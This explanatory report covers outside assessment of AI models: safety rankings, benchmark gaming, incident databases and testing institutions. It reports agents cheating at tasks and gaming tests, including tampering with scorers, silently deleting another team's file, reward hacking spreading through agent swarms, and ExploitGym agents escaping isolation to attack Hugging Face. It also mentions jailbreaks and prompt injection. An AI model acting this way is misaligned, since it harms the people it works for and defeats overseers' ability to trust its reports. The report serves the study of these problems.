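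OpenAI did not release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, until November, so it went weeks without a new flagship model at a time of intense competition. It has since said that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Under OpenAI's framework, that result also meant the model needed stronger safeguards before release.

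In both cases OpenAI had a standard for the results, which made a bad result harder to dismiss. But OpenAI ran the alignment tests and set the standard, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 doesn't show that outside assessors can stop a release. The company was also under unusual pressure. The FTC had begun investigating it that summer, and OpenAI signed the Accord the day after Reuters published its story. One cancelled release also doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that only just missed the standard, or with one it couldn't delay without losing customers to a competitor.

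Outside assessors have prompted smaller changes. METR stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and reported gaps, and OpenAI has since widened what it monitors. A company can make this kind of repair without losing sales. It is less clear whether a company would cancel a profitable release on an outsider's advice, and neither the Accord nor the published terms of the embedded assessments give an assessor the power to require it.

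### When a warning speeds up a rival

Publishing evidence of danger can also help competitors. If a company warns that its unreleased model can break into well-protected systems, defenders know to patch their software, but a rival also learns that it may be falling behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found a danger and must decide whether to warn the public, after which a rival decides whether to speed up its own research. The warning makes rushing look more dangerous, but it may also be a sign that the lab is ahead, which would give the rival more to gain from catching up.

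Suppose 60% of the labs that discover such a danger are well ahead in their research, and the rival will speed up only if it thinks the lab is at least 50% likely to be one of them. If the rival speeds up, a lab that is well ahead loses 40 and any other lab loses 20. A warning is worth 20 to either kind of lab, because defenders respond to it and make an accident less likely. Preparing a warning reduces the lab's payoff by between 0 and 100, with each amount equally likely.

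If the rival never reacted, a lab would warn whenever this cost was below 20, or 20% of the time. If the rival always reacted, the expected loss would cancel out the benefit and no lab would warn. In Ding's equilibrium, the rival reacts to a quarter of warnings. A leading lab then expects to lose 10 and warns 10% of the time, while other labs expect to lose 5 and warn 15% of the time. Leading labs are more common but warn less often, so half of all warnings come from them (0.6 × 10% = 0.4 × 15%). Speeding up and waiting are then equally good for the rival, which is why it sometimes does each.

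The labs with the most advanced systems are therefore the most likely to stay silent. Paying labs to issue warnings would also make the rival speed up more often, so an official who counted only the warnings would overestimate the policy's success. If a government added a reward of 20 per warning, a warning would be worth 40 and labs would issue twice as many. But the rival would now react to half of them, so it would speed up four times as often as before.

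Ding's conclusion is more encouraging without such rewards, when a lab's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of accidents. The lab will then issue a warning only if the defensive work prevents more harm than the faster rival causes, so in the model its voluntary warnings always reduce the overall risk.

Compulsory public reports would end developers' silence but would not stop them from racing. In the example, the rival would know that 60% of reports came from leading labs, which is above its threshold, so it would speed up every time. The effect on public safety would depend on how much the defenders could do with the extra warnings. This strengthens the case for combining disclosure with limits on speed that apply to every developer, as Amodei proposes.

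The evidence that real companies behave this way is thin. Ding points to April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme shortly afterwards, but Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the disclosure affected OpenAI's plans. Anthropic had also published test scores, so OpenAI didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from the disclosure. In another case, OpenAI reported that it began work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That supports the idea that companies react to signs of a rival's progress, but the case didn't involve safety.

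Letting labs warn a smaller audience in private can help. In Ding's model, it makes the rival less likely to react to each public warning. Embedded assessors offer a similar confidential channel, because they can examine sensitive evidence and publish only part of it. Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, arguing that publication could accelerate other developers.

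Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, describes the drawbacks of such secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so assessors should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies find it hard to share details with competitors privately and learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public reports. Readers who see only a verdict also can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

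Much of what Cotra wants companies to publish, such as how they test their monitors and how often those monitors fail, would tell a rival little about who is ahead. Publishing safety evidence conflicts most with protecting commercial secrets when the danger is the speed of AI progress. An estimate of how fast AI is improving Anthropic's next models is important safety evidence, but also what a competitor would most like to know.

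## Public safety tests and rankings

An outside assessor needs a developer's permission to look inside the company, but anyone who can buy access to a released model can test it and publish the result. Testing several companies' models the same way produces a ranking, and a low rank can cost a developer money even without a legal penalty. Customers can switch to a model that did better, journalists can name the worst performer, and engineers can choose to work elsewhere.

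Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers who each pay $50,000 a year, and repairing the fault behind a bad ranking would cost $2 million. Ignoring the cost of serving those customers, the repair pays for itself within a year if it stops more than 4% of them from leaving. The ranking gives the developer this incentive only if customers see it, and they should act on it only if the test measures something they care about.

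### Gray Swan's cheating test

On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published a new safety ranking, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent can cheat by tampering with the program that scores it, reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crossing a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

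| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's worst model cheated almost eight times as often as its best, so a buyer can't choose safely by brand.

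Faisal reports that each variant of a scenario ran five times. One variant for each of the 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, but 4.1% of 125 isn't a whole number, so some scenarios must have several variants, making the total larger. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. If GPT-6.2 Astra's score is based on a similar amount of data, its lead of 3.3 points over the two Claude models could be anywhere from −0.3 to 6.9 points. Chance could therefore explain which model came first, but not the gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

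Two models can also have the same average when one cheats occasionally on every kind of task and the other cheats constantly on one kind, which a customer could avoid giving it. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check which pattern a model follows.

News reports tend to leave out such details. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), published a day after the tracker's launch, described open models as "faring worst" in its headline. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst at resisting prompt injection. But on cheating, the four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, better than two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

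### Who pays the tester

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control of the results, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may be its customers. The tracker includes a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", after Gray Swan's own line of protected models. These models look more valuable when unprotected ones do badly.

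Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee. Nothing suggests that this connection helped OpenAI's models reach the top of the table, but Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so readers can't repeat the test to rule this out.

Even testers with formal independence rules can have such ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also judge a developer leniently for fear of losing future access.

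Disclosure at least lets readers judge how serious the problem is. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the lab's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

### Another test, another order

In another test of cheating, OpenAI's models did worse than Anthropic's, the reverse of Gray Swan's result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the study, which covered five models attempting hacking exercises, in July 2026. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Two other OpenAI models tried in 12.6% and 11.4% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 9.1% and 7.8%.

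The models in AISI's study were older, and later training may have changed their behaviour. The definitions also differ. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts going outside a task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit, while Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, which may not break any written rule.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test but differ widely in another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

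Someone also has to find the cheating, usually by having another AI model read what the agent did. Meta built a benchmark called HackBench to test these AI judges. It contains 169 records of agents at work, typically over a million characters long. A record has 264 commands on average, and usually only one is a cheat. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that the best judge scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of cheats a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A judge that found 65% of the cheating commands, and was right about 65% of the commands it flagged, would score about the same.

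*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that AI judges are much better at detecting cheating on programming tasks when it is obvious. A ranking that relies on them may therefore reward a model for cheating subtly. UK AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat and uses a program instead of an AI judge to detect when an agent takes them. This makes detection reliable for the planted cheats, but an agent may invent others.

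### Grading answers and grading companies

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, covers 12 types of hazard with 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones. It grades most models against a reference system. A model with less than half as many unsafe answers as the reference is "very good", and one with more than three times as many is "poor". If the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, a model could earn "very good" with nearly 120 unsafe answers in 12,000. The top grade, "excellent", requires a rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 unsafe answers in 12,000, regardless of the reference system.

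These prompts mostly resemble ordinary requests, so in October 2025 MLCommons added an early version of a test that uses jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Across 39 text models, safety scores were an average of about 20 percentage points lower with jailbreaks.

A model could get a perfect score on a test of unsafe answers by refusing every request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that prevents this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones it answers. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. An attacker would also leave filters off, but a hospital that added one could get better results than the model's score indicates.

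The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies rather than models in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts bases the grades on evidence about subjects such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got grades in the D range. A company-level index can cover things that model tests can't, such as whether staff may report dangers. But much of the evidence is published policy, so a company with good written policies could still get a high grade even if its model behaves badly.

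### When guessing beats admitting ignorance

A test's scoring can encourage bad habits in models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that models keep making up facts partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday gives a model a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while admitting ignorance gives it none. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

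A penalty for wrong answers can make "I don't know" a better choice than guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − k(1 − p) when it answers. Answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The table shows how each would score per 100 questions under different penalties for wrong answers.

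| Points lost per wrong answer | Answering pays above | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% confidence | 24 | 22 |
| 1/3 | 25% | −1 | 13 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

With no penalty, the model that made almost three times as many errors ranks higher. A penalty of just 0.05 points reverses the order.

Setting the penalty too high rewards models for not answering. With a penalty of 1, both models would have scored higher by answering nothing, but a model that never answers is useless. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each test to state its penalty in the instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer. The scores in the table are a little unfair because the instructions didn't tell either model that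 it would lose points.

### Leaked questions and hand-picked models

A model can also score well because its training data included the test. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models descriptions of software bugs from a popular coding benchmark, without showing them the code. Models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for bugs from projects outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that the models had partly memorized the benchmark's projects during training.

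AI agents with internet access can look up the answer during a test, which the US standards agency NIST calls "solution contamination". NIST had people check every case its software flagged in past tests, but warns that it may have missed others.

Developers can raise a score without changing the test or the training by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value by luck alone. The same would happen on a safety ranking that let developers submit privately and publish only their best result.

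### Safe, or just able?

Some safety scores mainly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single number summarising each model's general ability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general ability. A developer could climb a ranking based on such a test by training a larger model, with no extra work on safety.

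Cheating rates may have a similar weakness, because an agent that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate could therefore be low partly because Gray Swan's scenarios were easy for it. If so, its rate would rise on harder work.

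Cheating rates also depend on how easy the test makes cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular environment, and a customer whose systems leave more shortcuts open should expect a higher rate.

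### Tests that differ from real use

Many companies run agents in teams, where they can behave very differently than they do alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that seldom cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A ranking based on testing agents one at a time would miss this effect of teammates.

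Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed scores substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

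That may explain a result from peralice, who added one sentence to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but the 27-point fall is larger than the gap between first place and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in Gray Swan's table. A model that can work out what a test is for could rank far above one that behaves the same in real use.

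Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

### What hidden questions can fix

Gray Swan and MLCommons hide test questions so that developers can't train on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when every tester does this. Six simulated developers divide their budgets between general research, safety and products over 40 rounds. Customers choose a developer partly by its benchmark scores, but their satisfaction depends on its model's true abilities. The paper measures the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark.

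Switching from public to hidden tests narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened because the simulated hidden tests weighted skills differently from the public ones. Suppose a public medical test is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and a model scores 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning, for a total of 60.5. If the hidden version weights the two skills equally, the total rises to 65, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. When Dave and colleagues used the same weights in both versions, the pattern disappeared.

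A tester can therefore avoid the problem by checking that hidden questions cover the same mix of skills as the published description. The researchers chose the weights themselves and present the results as hypotheses, so the simulation can't show how common the problem is on real leaderboards. They also ran a small comparison on the conflict of interest that arises when a tester charges developers for submissions. The results were largely inconclusive, because market concentration moved in opposite directions depending on whether fixed rules or language models made the developers' decisions.

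Hidden questions are also harder to trust, since outsiders can't check whether they are fair. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but scores from different versions aren't comparable unless the tester reruns the old models. Rerunning Gray Swan's 20 models would take at least 20 × 25 × 5 = 2,500 runs each time.

Publishing several measures makes it harder to win by excelling at one. Google's newest Gemini models did badly on cheating compared with OpenAI's, but two of them had the best results on prompt injection. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against those two only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers should care more about these figures than about the cheating results. But a developer can usually find some measure on which it leads and advertise that one.

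### Checking scores against incidents

Real incidents can expose behaviour that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scoring program. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the ExploitGym team estimated 30–40% of the test's problems were unintentionally impossible. The agents' training had made them persist even when a task looked hopeless, so they tried to cheat. A benchmark with only solvable tasks might never provoke this behaviour.

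Incident records also have gaps. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, two months before the public heard about the attack. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Of these, 121 are severe, but nobody has verified the reports. Without usage figures, they also can't be converted into a rate of misbehavior, just as robotaxi crash counts can't be converted into a crash rate without mileage.

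### Have rankings changed what developers do?

Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. The tracker is too new to show any effect.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a longer but mixed record. Its average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after its researchers began asking developers to submit reports, and many companies disclosed information they had never published. By 2025 the average had lost most of that gain, though the questions had changed. Being ranked seems to have persuaded companies to answer researchers' requests, but not to disclose more each year.

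Chatbot Arena shows more clearly that a ranking can change a developer's behaviour, though not for the better. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version released for download later ranked 32nd. Meta had put effort into the ranking because a high place was valuable, and the site's rules allowed it to enter a model its customers couldn't get.

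Safety rankings could avoid this by testing only released models, as Gray Swan's tracker largely does. Google and xAI now have a reason to retrain the two models at the bottom of the tracker's cheating table. Any improvement will be convincing only if it also appears on new questions and in the models' everyday work.

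## Public purchasing, subsidies and shared test methods

Rankings, audits, insurance and court cases all need test methods, reference data and records of past failures, but no single company has enough reason to pay for them. Suppose a database of AI incidents would cost $10 million to build and save insurers $100 million by helping them price policies. An insurer with 5% of the market would save only $5 million, so it wouldn't build the database alone. It would also prefer to let competitors pay, since it could use the published data either way. Economists call such a resource a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who didn't contribute.

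A tester can keep results private and charge for access, but then most buyers learn nothing. An industry can also share the cost. Car insurers fund the IIHS, which carried out the independent robotaxi study, and CSIS notes that in 1896 fire insurers founded the main US body for drafting fire codes. Those insurers had a reason to contribute because they were already paying for crashes and fires. Many insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, which gives them fewer losses to learn from and less reason to contribute.

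### What a working system would include

A hospital that wants to know how often an AI note-taking tool endangers patients needs at least seven things it can't easily provide for itself.

| Part | What it does | What exists in late 2026, and who runs it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions of failure | Make results comparable | Broad definitions of an AI incident from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in EU law | Definitions precise enough to count, such as what makes a false statement "severe" |
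| Validated tests | Show whether a score predicts behaviour in real use | Tests from government institutes, MLCommons and private firms | Evidence linking most scores to actual harm |
| Records of use | Supply the denominator for a failure rate | Developers' private logs; Waymo's published mileage | A common unit and a duty to publish |
| Incident reporting | Reveals failures that tests miss | Public databases based on news and volunteers; some legal duties to report severe incidents | Protected reports of near misses |
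| Secure access | Lets assessors examine confidential evidence | Agreements that each developer negotiates | Standard terms and, in most cases, a legal right to access |
| Accredited laboratories | Show that a tester is competent | National schemes for other products; AIUC's accreditation of auditors for its own standard | Widely accepted qualifications for testing AI |
| A body that checks auditors | Catches bad audits | State approval of verifiers, starting with Connecticut's pilot in 2027 | A national inspector that can bar bad auditors |

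The parts depend on each other. For example, a count of wrong doses means little without records of use and an agreed rule on whether to include doses that a nurse corrected in time.

### A US testing centre that stopped publishing

The main US civilian body for testing AI models is a small centre at NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in 2026, including $10 million for the centre, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11.0 million and the administration's 2027 request at $28.0 million. The same request would cut overall funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%.

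Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously backed a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. If the bill passes, Congress will still have to approve the money each year.

Developers voluntarily let the centre test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order.

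By November the centre still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and money. Unpublished results can't help a hospital choose a product or help a developer that does well win customers.

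The executive order, EO 14409, also sets up classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities. If a model meets the threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first release to selected companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers for money. But several of these centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA director, whose decisions they would be checking, than of the developers.

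Some shared tests are still appearing. In July NIST announced an AI Technology Evaluation that will grade models on data reserved for testing (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. It has 600 private chemistry questions whose answers could serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes.

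FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models answered most questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dangerous. With 600 questions, the margin of error on the best score is about 4 percentage points either way, so the test can distinguish a leading model from an average one. It is weaker evidence of how much a model would help a novice make something harmful. Measuring that directly would require comparing novices who had a model with novices who didn't.

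### Britain's roadmap and its measurement centre

The UK government is trying to build a market for third-party checks of AI systems. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out the plan, and an £11 million fund supports new ways of doing these checks, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). In January 2026 the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, describes the centre as a central part of the fund. If the centre's money comes out of the £11 million, only £0.5 million is left for other projects.

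In June, the UK government launched an AI assurance consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS leads the work to make AI assurance a profession, while the measurement laboratory and UK AISI lead the work on methods. techUK, a trade association, runs the industry advisory group.

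The profession needs a common standard. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that practitioners had no universally accepted standards and didn't agree on who should write them. Participants from several organisations suggested that their own organisation was best placed to lead, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*.

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, its American counterpart. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for UK AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But it can't legally compel a company to share a model, so a developer that disliked one report could withhold its next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute's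 access is under threat.

### Making it safe to report a near miss

CSIS recommends starting with an incident database, which it calls the cheapest of its four proposals for making AI insurable. NIST would run the database, and reporting would be voluntary for routine incidents and mandatory for severe ones. The voluntary part would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year. NASA removes identifying details, and people who file reports get some protection from penalties.

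Suppose a nurse catches an AI tool's wrong drug dose before it reaches the patient. Reporting the mistake would cost the hospital $2,000 in staff time. A 1% chance that someone uses the report to win a $1 million lawsuit against the hospital would add an expected cost of $10,000. Other hospitals would gain $50,000 from the warning, but the reporting hospital would gain nothing, because it can read other hospitals' reports whether or not it files its own.

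Confidentiality would remove the $10,000 risk, but reporting would still cost $2,000, so the hospital needs a positive reason to report. If it faced a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine for the mistake, protection from the fine in return for reporting would be worth $5,000, leaving it $3,000 better off.

Such protection has to be narrow, or companies could use reports to escape responsibility. The aviation scheme's protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. US patient-safety law can keep a hospital's report out of court but doesn't shield the original medical record, so an injured patient still has evidence. The rules for an AI database could likewise protect a company's report but not the original system logs.

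Pilots also report to NASA, which can't punish them. NIST can't punish developers either, but it is part of the Commerce Department, where the FRONTIER Act would place the official who licenses verifiers. Companies might report less if they thought that official could read their original reports.

CSIS expects that once enough reports accumulate, actuaries will begin estimating how often incidents happen. Voluntary reports alone won't be enough for this. Suppose tool A has 40 reported failures in 8 million uses and tool B has 10 in 1 million. A's reported rate is 5 per million, half of B's. But if A's customers report half of all failures and B's report a tenth, the true rates are 10 and 100 per million. The database would be good at revealing new kinds of failure, but to estimate rates, an insurer would also need usage records and an estimate of how many failures go unreported.

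Compulsory reporting would be more complete than voluntary reporting. CSIS proposes requiring reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, where companies have the most to fear from disclosure. Such a requirement would probably need a new law, which could also set deadlines and protect reports from lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Roll Call reports that the House committee approved a bill for a voluntary NIST programme to track AI flaws.

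CSIS argues that most AI incidents are safer to publish than software vulnerabilities, since learning that a system invented a medical code doesn't help attackers. This is true of ordinary mistakes, but a report explaining which hidden instruction took control of an agent could help someone repeat the attack. The database would therefore need to delay or restrict some details.

### Who audits the auditors

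Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would be a non-profit whose standards would need government approval, and it could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would have tiers and specialties, so a firm could qualify to test a chatbot's safeguards without qualifying to assess biological risks.

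The accounting board gets most of its money from compulsory fees on public companies, so no company can leave the others to cover the cost. Compulsory fees on AI developers could fund an inspector for their industry in the same way.

Inspectors also need agreed standards for their work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe standardised training and accreditation for AI auditors as "nascent" and offer a prototype method. It includes questions for everyone involved with a system, a rubric for judging the answers and the system's results, and a report template. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were positive. However, a standard method is useful only if different assessors reach similar conclusions about the same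 system, and two trials are too few to show that they do.

### Why few customers ask for outside checks

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, concludes in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that demand for independent assurance falls short of its value. Demand comes from regulation, legal liability or customers' expectations, and it should grow as assessors improve and more people understand the risks. But buyers have little reason to pay for checks they don't trust, and assessors can't easily improve without paying clients, which limits the market's growth. Assessors also have trouble getting access to the systems and documents they need.

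techUK is more optimistic. It sees investors asking for assurance evidence, insurers taking it into account and purchasing teams writing AI governance into contracts. But the practitioners who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that market pressure would be enough without regulation and liability.

Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase demand eventually, but doesn't consider it a "ready-made lever". Insurers need many of the same things that assessors lack, so they can't support the market while it develops. Insurance also deals mainly with legal liability. A job applicant who never learns that a faulty tool rejected them won't sue, so the employer's insurer has no claim to pay and no reason to demand a better tool.

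### Government as a customer

A government can create demand for evidence of safety and reliability without regulating the whole market, by refusing to buy AI systems that lack it. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04 on buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The memo implements a presidential order for federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

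Under the memo, a company selling an agency a chatbot that answers questions about benefits must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of the system, user guides, and a way for users to report bad answers. A model card typically describes a model's training, limits and test results. The agency can also ask for more detail about training and evaluations.

The agency's own staff check this material. Without it, the agency can't show that it has met the memo's minimum, so the vendor risks losing the sale. A vendor that breaks the contract's terms on truthfulness or neutrality gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. After that, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. Lying to get federal money can also lead to a False Claims Act case, in which the government can recover three times its losses.

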